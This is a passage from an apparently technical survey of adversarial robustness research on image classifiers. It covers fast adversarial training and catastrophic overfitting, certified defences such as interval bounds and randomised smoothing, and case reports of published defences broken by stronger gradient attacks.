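Almost all the parts of the fast recipe were available by 2017. ResNet-18 dates from 2016, and the papers on cyclic learning rates, half-precision training and DAWNBench came out in 2017, although the winning DAWNBench entries followed in 2018. Half precision needed cards with special circuits to be fast, and the RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer card that had them, only went on sale in 2018. But even if half precision accounts for as much as a factor of 2, PGD-7 with the rest of the fast recipe would have taken about 35 minutes instead of more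 than three days.

A slightly different form of the random start was also available by 2017, when Tramèr and colleagues combined a random step with FGSM. Their version moved every pixel up or down by exactly half the budget and then took an FGSM step of the same size. Wong and colleagues compared the variants on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, with 10 runs of each. The 2017 version averaged 34.6% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs must have worked quite well. A group that repeated the experiment a few times might have noticed that the method was unstable but could work. Drawing the noise uniformly from the whole budget raised the average to 72.9%, and taking a full step as well raised it to 86.2%, with a standard deviation under 1 point.

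Gupta and colleagues found that adversarial examples from the early epochs contribute little to the final model, since its weights have changed so much by the end. Starting with unaltered images and switching to PGD later made training up to 2.5 times faster, with similar or better accuracy. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues had already delayed introducing adversarial examples.

On CIFAR-10, the four-day run was mostly a result of habit. Shafahi and colleagues kept Mądry and colleagues' network and settings, which made the comparison clean but kept the slow recipe in use in 2019. The long schedule may not even have helped, since Rice, Wong and Kolter reported in 2020 that robust accuracy on test images starts to fall when PGD training goes on too long. The iteration constraint that researchers complained about was real for anyone who used the standard code, but a bigger cluster wasn't the only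 solution. With the fast recipe, one GPU can finish about 20 of the 40-epoch PGD-7 runs in a day.

However, Mądry and colleagues had found that robust models needed larger networks, so a small one would have seemed a poor choice. The small network was also less accurate on unaltered images, at 82.5% after PGD-7 training compared with 87.3% for the wide one.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues noticed that in failed FGSM runs, the model becomes fairly robust at first, and then its accuracy under PGD drops to zero within an epoch or two. They called this catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed one such run, a ResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM at ε = 8. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The network had reached the degenerate solution that Tramèr and colleagues described.

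To see what had changed, they measured how well the gradient at an image agrees with the gradient at a random point nearby:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

This gradient alignment is 1 if the gradient points the same way throughout the perturbation budget, in which case a single FGSM step finds the worst perturbation. It is near 0 if its directions are unrelated. In the failed run, it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

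The same thing happened in a network with a single layer of four filters, so it doesn't require a deep or large network. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise, and setting it to zero brought the alignment back from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't find individual filters that caused it.

They also disagreed with Wong and colleagues about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought that it gave the network more varied perturbations, whereas plain FGSM moves every pixel by exactly ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD-10 to push every pixel to the edge of the budget as well. The model reached 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD-10, so variety was not what mattered. Their own explanation is that the random start makes the perturbation smaller, because noise and step partly cancel. The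 root-mean-square change per pixel is

$$\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

and over a shorter distance, a single gradient is a better guide. The table applies the formula to Wong and colleagues' results at ε = 8 and adds a test by Andriushchenko and Flammarion in the last row.

| Start | Step size α | Typical change per pixel | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
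| Unaltered image | 8 | 8.0 | 0.0% |
| Random | 8 | 6.5 | 44.0% |
| Random | 10 | 7.1 | 46.1% |
| Random | 16 | 8.0 | 0.0% |
| Unaltered image | 7 | 7.0 | 45.4% |

Both failures occur where the typical change equals the full budget. Plain FGSM with a step of 7 instead of 8 does as well as FGSM with a random start, although the step-7 result used early stopping, which keeps the model from before any collapse. If this explanation is right, a researcher in 2015 could have trained a fairly robust CIFAR-10 model with FGSM by making the step slightly smaller.

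Early stopping is simple, since a 5-step PGD attack on one batch per epoch is enough to detect the collapse. With it, the first model in the table reached 38.9% accuracy under attack. But that model classified only 71.1% of unaltered images correctly, about 14 percentage points below the models that didn't collapse.

### When fast training fails

Starting FGSM from a random point lets adversarial training tolerate larger perturbations, but it still fails when ε is large enough. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training works up to ε = 6. Adding a random start extends this to ε = 9, but accuracy falls to 0% at ε = 10. Free training and PGD-2 also collapse, at somewhat larger ε. At ε = 16, early stopping raises the accuracy of FGSM with a random start to 22.2%, compared with 30.7% for PGD-10.

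GradAlign adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the loss. With this penalty, FGSM training didn't collapse even at ε = 32, but it took about three times as long. At ε = 8, FGSM with GradAlign reached 47.6% robust accuracy, slightly less than PGD-2, which should take only about 1.5 times as long as plain FGSM training. GradAlign is therefore worth its compute mainly at larger ε, where PGD-2 is unreliable.

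Researchers have since published many remedies. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) still described avoiding the collapse at large budgets without extra compute as an unsolved issue, and proposed adding noise to the images themselves. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared more than ten fast methods under the same conditions and found that more robust methods still tended to take longer to train. In its test of six ways to choose the starting point, five took 51 minutes and reached between 41.3% and 43.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. The sixth, which trained a second network to do this, took 83 minutes and reached 47.9%.

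There is still no agreed explanation for the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links it to the network forgetting features that several classes share. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare it to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that a network has learned to respond to, and say that a systematic account is missing. The title of *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) gives another explanation. *SORA* (2026), which presents a newer fast method, still uses the random start and GradAlign as baselines. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) offers a common framework for comparing such methods fairly, which suggests that mismatched baselines are still a problem six years later.

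### Small budgets on ImageNet

Wong and colleagues' ImageNet run took about 38 million gradient passes, less than 1% of the number in a 110-epoch PGD-30 run, and many of them were on shrunken images. But the resulting model, trained in 12 hours, resists perturbations of 2 levels per pixel, while the company laboratories had trained models to resist perturbations of 16. The faster runs do not show that one-step training would work for perturbations that large.

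There are good reasons to doubt that the fast recipe would work on ImageNet at ε = 16. Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated it on ImageNet and found that at ε = 2 and ε = 4 even plain FGSM training doesn't collapse, so the random start, the paper's main new idea, wasn't needed to prevent a collapse. At ε = 6, training with the random start failed after three epochs and plain FGSM training did not, the opposite of what happens on CIFAR-10. This reversal may be chance, because they had compute for only one run of each, but the failure shows that the recipe can break down well below ε = 16. Free training also became much less effective as ε grew, and Shafahi and colleagues tested it only up to ε = 7.

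Even at ε = 4, FGSM training produced slightly less robust models than free training in Wong and colleagues' tests. That puts it several points below PGD-2 training, though Shafahi and colleagues had tested PGD-2 with a slightly different attack.

The ordinary part of the speed-up, including the 15-epoch schedule, might also have worked at the large budget of ε = 16. PGD-30 on that schedule would have taken 31 passes per image instead of 2, or about 190 hours for a ResNet-50 on the same four cards. Eight days per run is slow but would have been feasible at a university. None of these groups reported trying it, so it remained unknown whether such a short schedule gives useful robustness at that budget.

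## Certified defences: the cost of proving robustness

Nearly all the robust accuracies in the last two sections were measured by running attacks and counting the test images on which they failed. A certified defence instead proves that no perturbation within the budget can change the model's prediction for a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which this proof succeeds.

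An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss for an image, and a proof gives an upper bound. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. A wide gap between the two can mean a weak attack or a weak proof method.

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) point out in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* that the difference also affects training. Adversarial training can end up at weights that make the attack work badly without making the model robust, as one-step training often did. Training that minimises an upper bound on the loss tends to avoid weights where the bound is loose, because the bound overstates the loss there.

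### Exact verification

Most image classifiers are built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If the sign of each ReLU's input is fixed, the whole network is linear, and standard software can quickly check whether an allowed perturbation changes the label. But the inputs to n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses, each with three conditions, and asks for true or false values that satisfy at least one condition in every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause:

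$$y = 1-\max\big(0,\; 1-(q_1+q_2+q_3)\big)$$

The result for each clause is 1 if any of its three conditions holds and 0 otherwise. The network adds up these results, so its output can equal the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for checking any network would therefore solve any such puzzle quickly.

Real networks can be easier to verify than the worst case. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, considers both cases of a ReLU, active and inactive, only when it has to. They tested it on aircraft collision avoidance networks with 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs, and deciding about 10% of the ReLUs often settled the rest. Even so, proving one network robust around one input took 6 seconds for the smallest perturbation they tried and 4 hours for one ten times as large. Proving another property of a single network took 50 hours. A CIFAR-10 classifier is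 much larger, with 3,072 inputs and many thousands of ReLUs. Reluplex also rounds its numbers to save time, so its answers are not strictly proofs.

### Integer programming

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, made exact verification 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. Their verifier first computes limits l and u on the input x of each ReLU, over all allowed perturbations of the image. If both limits are on the same side of zero, the ReLU is stable and behaves linearly. Otherwise it is unstable, and the verifier adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

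$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge x,\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad y\le x-l(1-a)$$

Setting a to 0 forces the output y to be 0, and setting it to 1 forces y to equal x. Only unstable ReLUs need such a choice, so their number matters much more than the size of the network.

The table shows results for one small MNIST network design with 4,804 ReLUs, trained in two ways. Perturbation budgets are on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The verifier had a time limit of 20 minutes per image.

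| Training | ε | Seconds per image | Error under PGD | Error the verifier demonstrated | Error the verifier could not rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against a provable bound | 0.1 | 3.5 | 4.1% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Against PGD | 0.1 | 136 | 4.1% | 4.2% | 7.2% |
| Against a provable bound | 0.3 | 5.1 | 22.7% | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| Against a provable bound | 0.4 | 5.1 | 39.2% | 49.0% | 49.0% |

At the largest perturbation budget, PGD missed adversarial examples for almost a tenth of the test set. At a budget of 0.1 it missed very few, so surviving PGD is much better evidence of robustness at small budgets than at large ones.

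Checking the full test set at a perturbation size of 0.1 took about 10 hours on eight ordinary processors, roughly as long as training the network on a GPU. The PGD-trained network has the same design but took nearly 40 times as long to verify. It averaged 546 unstable ReLUs per image, compared with 121 for the other network.

This helps to explain why Wong and colleagues could not verify their FGSM-trained and PGD-trained MNIST networks at ε = 0.3 in reasonable time. Tjeng and colleagues' bound-trained network, with the same small design and the same kind of solver, took five seconds per image at the same ε, so neither the network's size nor the value of ε was enough to cause the failure. The likely cause is that training against attacks leaves many ReLUs unstable.

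More hardware would have helped only a little. A laboratory can spread the images over many machines, but each extra unstable ReLU can double the work on a hard image. Changing the training helps far more but reduces accuracy. The bound-trained network at 0.3 misclassified 11.4% of unaltered digits, compared with 0.8% for Wong and colleagues' networks.

### Training against a bound

Exact verification is too slow to run inside a training loop, so researchers looked for upper bounds on the loss that were faster to compute and that training could lower directly.

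Raghunathan and colleagues did this for networks with one hidden layer. For two classes, let f be the wrong class's score minus the correct one's. A perturbation can raise it at most to

$$f(x) + \varepsilon \max_{\tilde x}\lVert\nabla f(\tilde x)\rVert_1$$

where the maximum covers every allowed version of the image. FGSM, by contrast, uses the gradient only at the image itself. Finding the true maximum is too hard, so they replaced it with a semidefinite program, an optimisation over matrices that has no false optima and whose solution is never below the true maximum. This part of the bound depends only on the weights, so one calculation serves for every image. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, it guaranteed an error of at most 35%.

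Much of that 35% may have come from a loose bound. Tjeng and colleagues later lowered the limit to 30.8% for a network trained with this method, and found adversarial examples for only 14.4% of images. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) followed with a tighter version in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*. It works for any ReLU network and gave useful guarantees for three networks that had not been trained for it, on which earlier bounds were loose.

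Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, used a simpler relaxation that works for deeper networks. They replaced each unstable ReLU with a triangle:

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge x,\qquad y\le \frac{u\,(x-l)}{u-l}$$

The triangle contains every output the ReLU can produce, along with some it can't. If no point in this larger set changes the label, no real perturbation does either. The problem is now a linear program, and a single backward pass through a slightly modified network gives a valid bound on its solution.

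The slow part is computing the bounds l and u for the hidden ReLUs. This takes one pass for each input value and another for each unstable ReLU, so the total work grows with the square of the network's size. Wong and Kolter needed five hours on one Titan X to train a small MNIST network, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. The network's certified error was 5.8% at ε = 0.1, compared with 35% for the semidefinite method. They called the approach "completely infeasible" for ImageNet, where a typical input has 150,528 values, compared with 784 for an MNIST digit.

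### Ten times the network, the same certified accuracy

Wong, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, removed most of this obstacle within a year. The slow passes serve to compute ℓ1 norms, sums of absolute values, of very long vectors. A random projection can estimate such a norm:

$$\lVert \nu\rVert_1 \approx \operatorname{median}\big(|\nu^{T}R|\big)$$

Each column of R contains independent draws from a Cauchy distribution. A sum of Cauchy variables weighted by ν is also a Cauchy variable, and the median of its absolute value equals the norm of ν. With a fixed number of columns, usually 50, the computation grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Training can use these estimates even though they aren't proofs, and the final test can compute the bound exactly.

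An MNIST epoch with 10 projections took less than a minute on a GTX 1080 Ti, and the group could now train on CIFAR-10. The table gives results for single networks, with ε on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Network | ReLUs | Seconds per epoch | Certified accuracy, ε = 2 | Certified accuracy, ε = 8 | Accuracy on unaltered images, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6,244 | 48 | 47.3% | 20.8% | 27.8% |
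| Large | 62,464 | 466 | 53.4% | 16.6% | 19.4% |
| ResNet | 107,496 | 1,685 | 53.9% | 21.8% | 28.7% |

At this rate, 100 epochs of the ResNet would take about two days, which is feasible for a university group. But at ε = 8 the ResNet took 35 times as long per epoch as the small network and gained one percentage point, while the large network did worse than the small one. The ResNet was less accurate on unaltered images than the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues was under attack (45.8%).

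Wong and colleagues (2018) explain that the bound acts as a heavy penalty on the weights and drives many of them to exactly zero, so a larger network leaves much of its capacity unused. To address this, they train a cascade of networks, each only on the images that the earlier ones could not certify. This raised certified accuracy to 63.6% at ε = 2 and 29.0% at ε = 8.

Better verification after training would not have helped much. Tjeng and colleagues ran their exact verifier on a ResNet trained this way and certified 22.4% of images at ε = 8, while PGD left 23.5% correctly classified, so the proof missed almost none of the finished network's robustness. The loose bound had already harmed the network during training.

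### Interval bounds and CROWN-IBP

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, went back to the simplest bound available. They track a lower and an upper limit for every unit, ignoring how the units depend on each other. For a layer with weights W and biases b, an interval with centre μ and half-width r becomes

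$$\mu' = W\mu+b,\qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

and a ReLU is then applied to both ends. This takes about as much work as two forward runs, however large the network is, so each training step needs less compute than one of PGD-7.

The bound can be very loose. If a layer subtracts a value from itself, the result is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range twice as wide as the value's own range. On an ordinary network, such errors grow with each layer until the bound is useless. But training can find weights that keep the intervals narrow, especially if ε starts near zero and grows slowly.

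In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) combined the two approaches in a method called CROWN-IBP. It bounds the hidden layers with fast intervals and the output with a tighter linear bound, computed backwards through the network. The backward computation needs one pass per class instead of one per hidden unit. During training, the method gradually gives less weight to the linear bound and more to the intervals.

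| Method | Certified accuracy, ε = 2 | Certified accuracy, ε = 8 | Accuracy on unaltered images, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bound, single ResNet | 54% | 22% | 29% |
| Linear bound, cascade | 64% | 29% | 29% |
| Interval bounds | 50% | 32% | 49% |
| CROWN-IBP | 54% | 33% | 46% |

At ε = 8, the loosest bound beat a tighter one that took far more compute, perhaps because the looser bound is simpler to optimise. So neither compute nor tightness alone explains the low certified accuracy. The networks have to be both accurate and easy to bound, and these aims conflict. Gowal and colleagues also trained on ImageNet images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. The method could run at that scale, but it certified only about 6% of images at ε = 1, a guarantee too weak to be of much use.

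### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses only the network's outputs. The defender adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and takes the most common label. A small perturbation barely changes the distribution of the noisy copies, so it can't much change how often each label comes up. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues derived a first guarantee from this idea and applied it to ImageNet in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018). Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derived the tightest possible guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

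Suppose that the network gives the winning label to a share p of all noisy copies, with p above one half. In the worst case, the network's decision boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the perturbation δ. The share then falls to

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma\big)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The label still wins as long as this is above one half, so no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

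$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer. With σ = 0.25, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a share of 90% gives a radius of 0.32, and 99% gives 0.58.

Training a smoothed classifier is ordinary except that the trainer adds noise to the images so that the network learns to classify noisy copies. Each image still takes one gradient pass per epoch. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, got better results by adding adversarial training. Their attack averages the gradient over several noisy copies, so training with K attack steps and m copies takes m(K + 1) passes per image. The extra compute improves robustness somewhat, unlike in the larger bound-trained networks.

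### The compute needed to certify an image

Nobody can compute p exactly, so the defender estimates a cautious lower limit for it from a sample of noisy copies of the image. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. The guarantee is therefore statistical, although the defender can make the chance of error as small as they like.

A forward run takes roughly a third of the compute of a gradient pass, so certifying one image takes the equivalent of about 33,000 gradient passes, compared with 20 for attacking it with PGD-20. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes about 330 million, four times as many as the PGD-7 training run of Mądry and colleagues. With smoothing, most of the defender's compute goes to testing instead of training. Unlike adversarial training, smoothing also adds compute for every image the model processes,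 since even an uncertified prediction needs a vote.

Cohen and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image on one RTX 2080 Ti, or 42 hours for the test set. An ImageNet image took 110 seconds, so all 50,000 validation images would have taken 64 days. They certified 500 of them instead, which takes 15 hours but leaves a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

A group with less compute can use 1,000 copies instead of 100,000. Certification would then take a hundredth of the time, or 15 hours for the full ImageNet validation set, but the certified radius would be smaller, especially when nearly all the copies get the same label. With σ at 0.25, the radius falls from about 0.32 to 0.28 if 90% of the copies agree, and from 0.95 to 0.62 if they all do.

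### ImageNet and the choice of norm

Smoothing gave the first substantial guarantees on full-size ImageNet images, but for a different kind of perturbation. Its radius limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, whereas most of the work in earlier sections limits the change to each pixel value. An attacker who changes all 150,528 values of an ImageNet input by ε produces a change of length

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 388\,\varepsilon$$

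so the certified radius must be 388 times as large as ε to rule out every such attack. The second column below converts each radius to the largest per-pixel budget that it fully covers, on the 0 to 255 scale.

| ℓ2 radius | ε covered | Cohen and colleagues, certified accuracy | Salman and colleagues, certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 49% | 56% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 37% | 45% |
| 2.0 | 1.3 | 19% | 28% |
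| 3.0 | 2.0 | 12% | 20% |

For comparison, the ImageNet model that Wong and colleagues trained in 12 hours kept 43% accuracy under attack at ε = 2. Certifying robustness to the budget of 16 that the company laboratories used would need an ℓ2 radius of 24, far larger than any in the table. This comparison is unfavourable to smoothing, because an ℓ2 certificate also covers attacks that concentrate the whole change in a few pixels, which a per-pixel budget forbids.

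On CIFAR-10, where the factor is only 55, smoothing can be competitive. Using extra training data, Salman and colleagues certified 68% of images at ε = 2, compared with 64% for the cascade. ε = 8 requires a radius of 1.74, and they certified about 24% of images at 1.75, fewer than were certified with interval bounds.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that, for a broad class of noise distributions, the largest per-pixel (ℓ∞) ε that smoothing can certify shrinks as the number of pixels grows. Switching to another distribution in this class doesn't remove this limit, and neither does drawing more samples, so the norm is a bigger obstacle than compute to certifying large images against ℓ∞ attacks.

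### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

For per-pixel budgets, progress since 2019 has been slow. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) certified about 63% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 2 and 35% at ε = 8 with ordinary ReLU networks, and the second figure is only two points above CROWN-IBP. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still uses a seven-layer network, in line with other recent work, and its largest dataset is TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, at ε = 1. A network of this size needs little compute by current standards. Exact verification after training may be one reason to keep networks small, but the results from 2018 suggest that larger ones would not help much without better training methods.

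Smoothing has improved more, largely by using models that other groups had already trained. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise before passing each copy to a standard classifier. They certified 71% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 without training anything themselves, although training the two downloaded models had taken other groups a great deal of compute. In the comparison in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), methods based on diffusion models still had the highest certified accuracy on ImageNet, but the paper's own method is 9 to 12 times faster.

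Certifying robustness on small images no longer requires a powerful machine. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracies for CIFAR-10 from a Raspberry Pi 4, a computer the size of a credit card. But the certified radii are still small. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) claims the best results among the methods it compares, with 44.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at 1.5. If these are ℓ2 radii, as is usual for such methods, the ImageNet radius corresponds to a change of about one brightness level per pixel.

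## Case reports: published defences broken by small teams

Proofs covered only small perturbations, so most researchers who proposed a defence before 2020 attacked it themselves and reported its accuracy under attack. Small teams then showed repeatedly that these figures were far too high. Early in 2018, Athalye and two colleagues at MIT and Berkeley tested all nine defences accepted by that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. The team found that seven relied on what it called obfuscated gradients, and its attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

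| Defence | Data | Obstacle for the attacker | Designers' accuracy | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered gradients | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Shattered gradients | Over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Shattered gradients | – | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Random gradients | – | 0% |
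| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Random gradients | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing gradients | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing gradients | 70% or more | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None | 16% | 15% |
| PGD training | CIFAR-10 | None | 46% | 47% |

Most rows use ε = 8. The row for cascade adversarial training uses about half that, and the rows for input transformations and Defense-GAN limit the Euclidean length of the change instead. Local intrinsic dimensionality was proposed as a way to study and detect adversarial images, not as a defence.

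The PGD training of Mądry and colleagues survived, and its designers had already run all the checks that Athalye and colleagues recommended, but its value on ImageNet was still an open question. Cascade adversarial training survived mainly because its designers had tested it with a strong attack and made only modest claims. PGD training kept over 70% accuracy at the same perturbation budget.

### How a defence hides its gradients

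A defence obfuscates gradients if it leaves attacks such as PGD without a useful gradient but does not remove the adversarial examples. PGD then fails, so the model looks robust.

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of switches. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 turns on the first six and leaves the other four off. A small change to the pixel usually flips no switch, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues call such gradients shattered. Their remedy, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the real defence forwards but substitutes a smooth function when computing the gradient. For thermometer encoding, they replaced each switch with a ramp. If a defence first cleans the image with a function g that changes it only slightly, the attacker can treat g as if it did nothing:

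$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps it still leads to an adversarial example.

Other defences transform the image or the network at random each time, so a gradient from one random draw says little about the next. The attacker can average over several draws t₁ to tₙ:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

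PixelDefend and Defense-GAN use an image generator to clean the picture in many steps, and gradients computed back through all those steps vanish or explode. BPDA avoids this by skipping the cleaning on the backward pass. It succeeded on only 45% of images against Defense-GAN. A second attack searched among the images the generator can produce, and ran 50,000 steps per digit in under a minute. This attack would defeat an ideal version of Defense-GAN, but the real version's imperfect cleaning disrupted it.

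### Warning signs in the original papers

Some of the original results were signs that the designers had tested their defences with weak attacks. With adversarial training added, thermometer encoding appeared to keep 80% accuracy under a white-box attack, yet examples made on a different model reduced it to 67%. An attacker with the weights can do anything that an attacker without them can, so the white-box attack must have been weak. The new attack reduced accuracy to 30%, lower than that of PGD training alone. Defense-GAN's designers had allowed changes of any size, yet their attack fooled even their most vulnerable model on only 30% of images. With no limit on changes, an attacker can replace the picture with one of another class, so a working attack should succeed on every image.

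Two papers gave compute as a reason for not testing their defences against a stronger attack. PixelDefend cited the computation required as well as vanishing gradients. "Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization" called an attack on a larger set of random patterns "computationally impossible". Its defence resizes a picture to between 299 and 330 pixels across and pads it to 331, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. Using all of them for 1,000 steps would take 12.5 million gradient passes per image, or about 19 hours on one V100 at the speed estimated for Xie and colleagues' networks. Compute seemed to be a constraint only because the designers had the wrong attack in mind. Sampling ten patterns per step would take about a minute. Athalye and colleagues used sampling, and every targeted attack succeeded.

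The attackers didn't report their total compute, but their settings allow a rough estimate. At the speed of Wong and colleagues' graphics card, 100 attack steps on each CIFAR-10 test image would take about an hour, and 10,000 steps about four days. Averaging over random draws multiplies these times by the number of draws. On ImageNet, 10,000 steps on each of 1,000 images would take about 15 hours. The defenders didn't need much compute either, since most of the broken defences added a component to a classifier trained in the usual way.

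The attackers' time was scarcer than their compute. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that complete code was available for only four of the nine defences, and that re-implementing the defences took five times as long as evaluating them.

### An error in the attack paper

Re-implementing defences also led to a mistake in the ICLR study. Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off some of a network's units and averages the outputs of many runs, but Carlini left out the averaging when he re-implemented it. To restore accuracy on unaltered images, he had to keep more units switched on than the original paper prescribed, which weakened the defence.

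Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, corrected this and found that the published attack no longer worked. Even with more than 10,000 steps, it produced the chosen wrong label on fewer than half of the images. Adversarial examples made on the undefended network succeeded on 70%. So they kept the random pruning on the forward pass and took gradients from the undefended network, which reduced the defence's accuracy to 0.1%.

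The original conclusion was therefore right, but for two years it was based on a test of the wrong model. Dhillon and Carlini found the error only because both groups had released their code. The case also shows that running an attack for more steps can achieve little when the gradient is poor.

### Adversarial logit pairing

In March 2018, Kannan and colleagues at Google Brain, who were testing PGD training on ImageNet, also proposed adversarial logit pairing. Logits are a network's raw class scores. The method makes an adversarial version x̃ of each image x and penalises the network for scoring the two differently:

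$$J(\theta)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D\big(f(x_i),\,f(\tilde x_i)\big)$$

J is the usual training loss, f gives the logits, D measures the distance between them, m is the number of images in the batch, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty was meant to train the network to recognise the altered cat as the same cat, not merely as another member of the class "cat".

Kannan and colleagues' method seemed to raise robust accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 16 from 3.9% to 27.9%, after a six-day run on 53 GPUs. But none of the attacks in the test took more than 10 steps. Kannan and colleagues did warn that other researchers might develop attacks against it.

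A network can also reduce the penalty without becoming robust, by making harmful perturbations hard to find in a few gradient steps. When the training attack fails to find one, the two versions get similar scores.

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested an ImageNet model that Google had released. They began with Google's evaluation code and raised the number of attack steps from the default of 20 to 100, which sharply reduced accuracy. They then wrote a standard PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. At ε = 16, the model classified 0.6% of images correctly, and the attack produced the chosen wrong label on 98.6%. When any wrong label counted as success, accuracy was 0.1%. In plots, the loss around individual images was often bumpier than for an ordinary network, so the attack needed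 more steps to succeed.

In private correspondence, Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but said that the figures in their paper came from different models, which they had not released and were still investigating. Their reply is partly justified, because the released model was a residual network, while the 27.9% came from an Inception v3. The released model was also trained to classify only unaltered images, whereas they mainly recommended combining logit pairing with adversarial training.

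The refutation therefore doesn't strictly apply to the model behind the 27.9% result. It shows that the method can produce a model that passes a short test without being robust, and that a 10-step test can't support the original claim. Compute was an obstacle to reproducing the disputed model, though not to running the attack. An outside group couldn't download the model, and retraining it would have taken months on a university workstation.

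### Thousands of restarts

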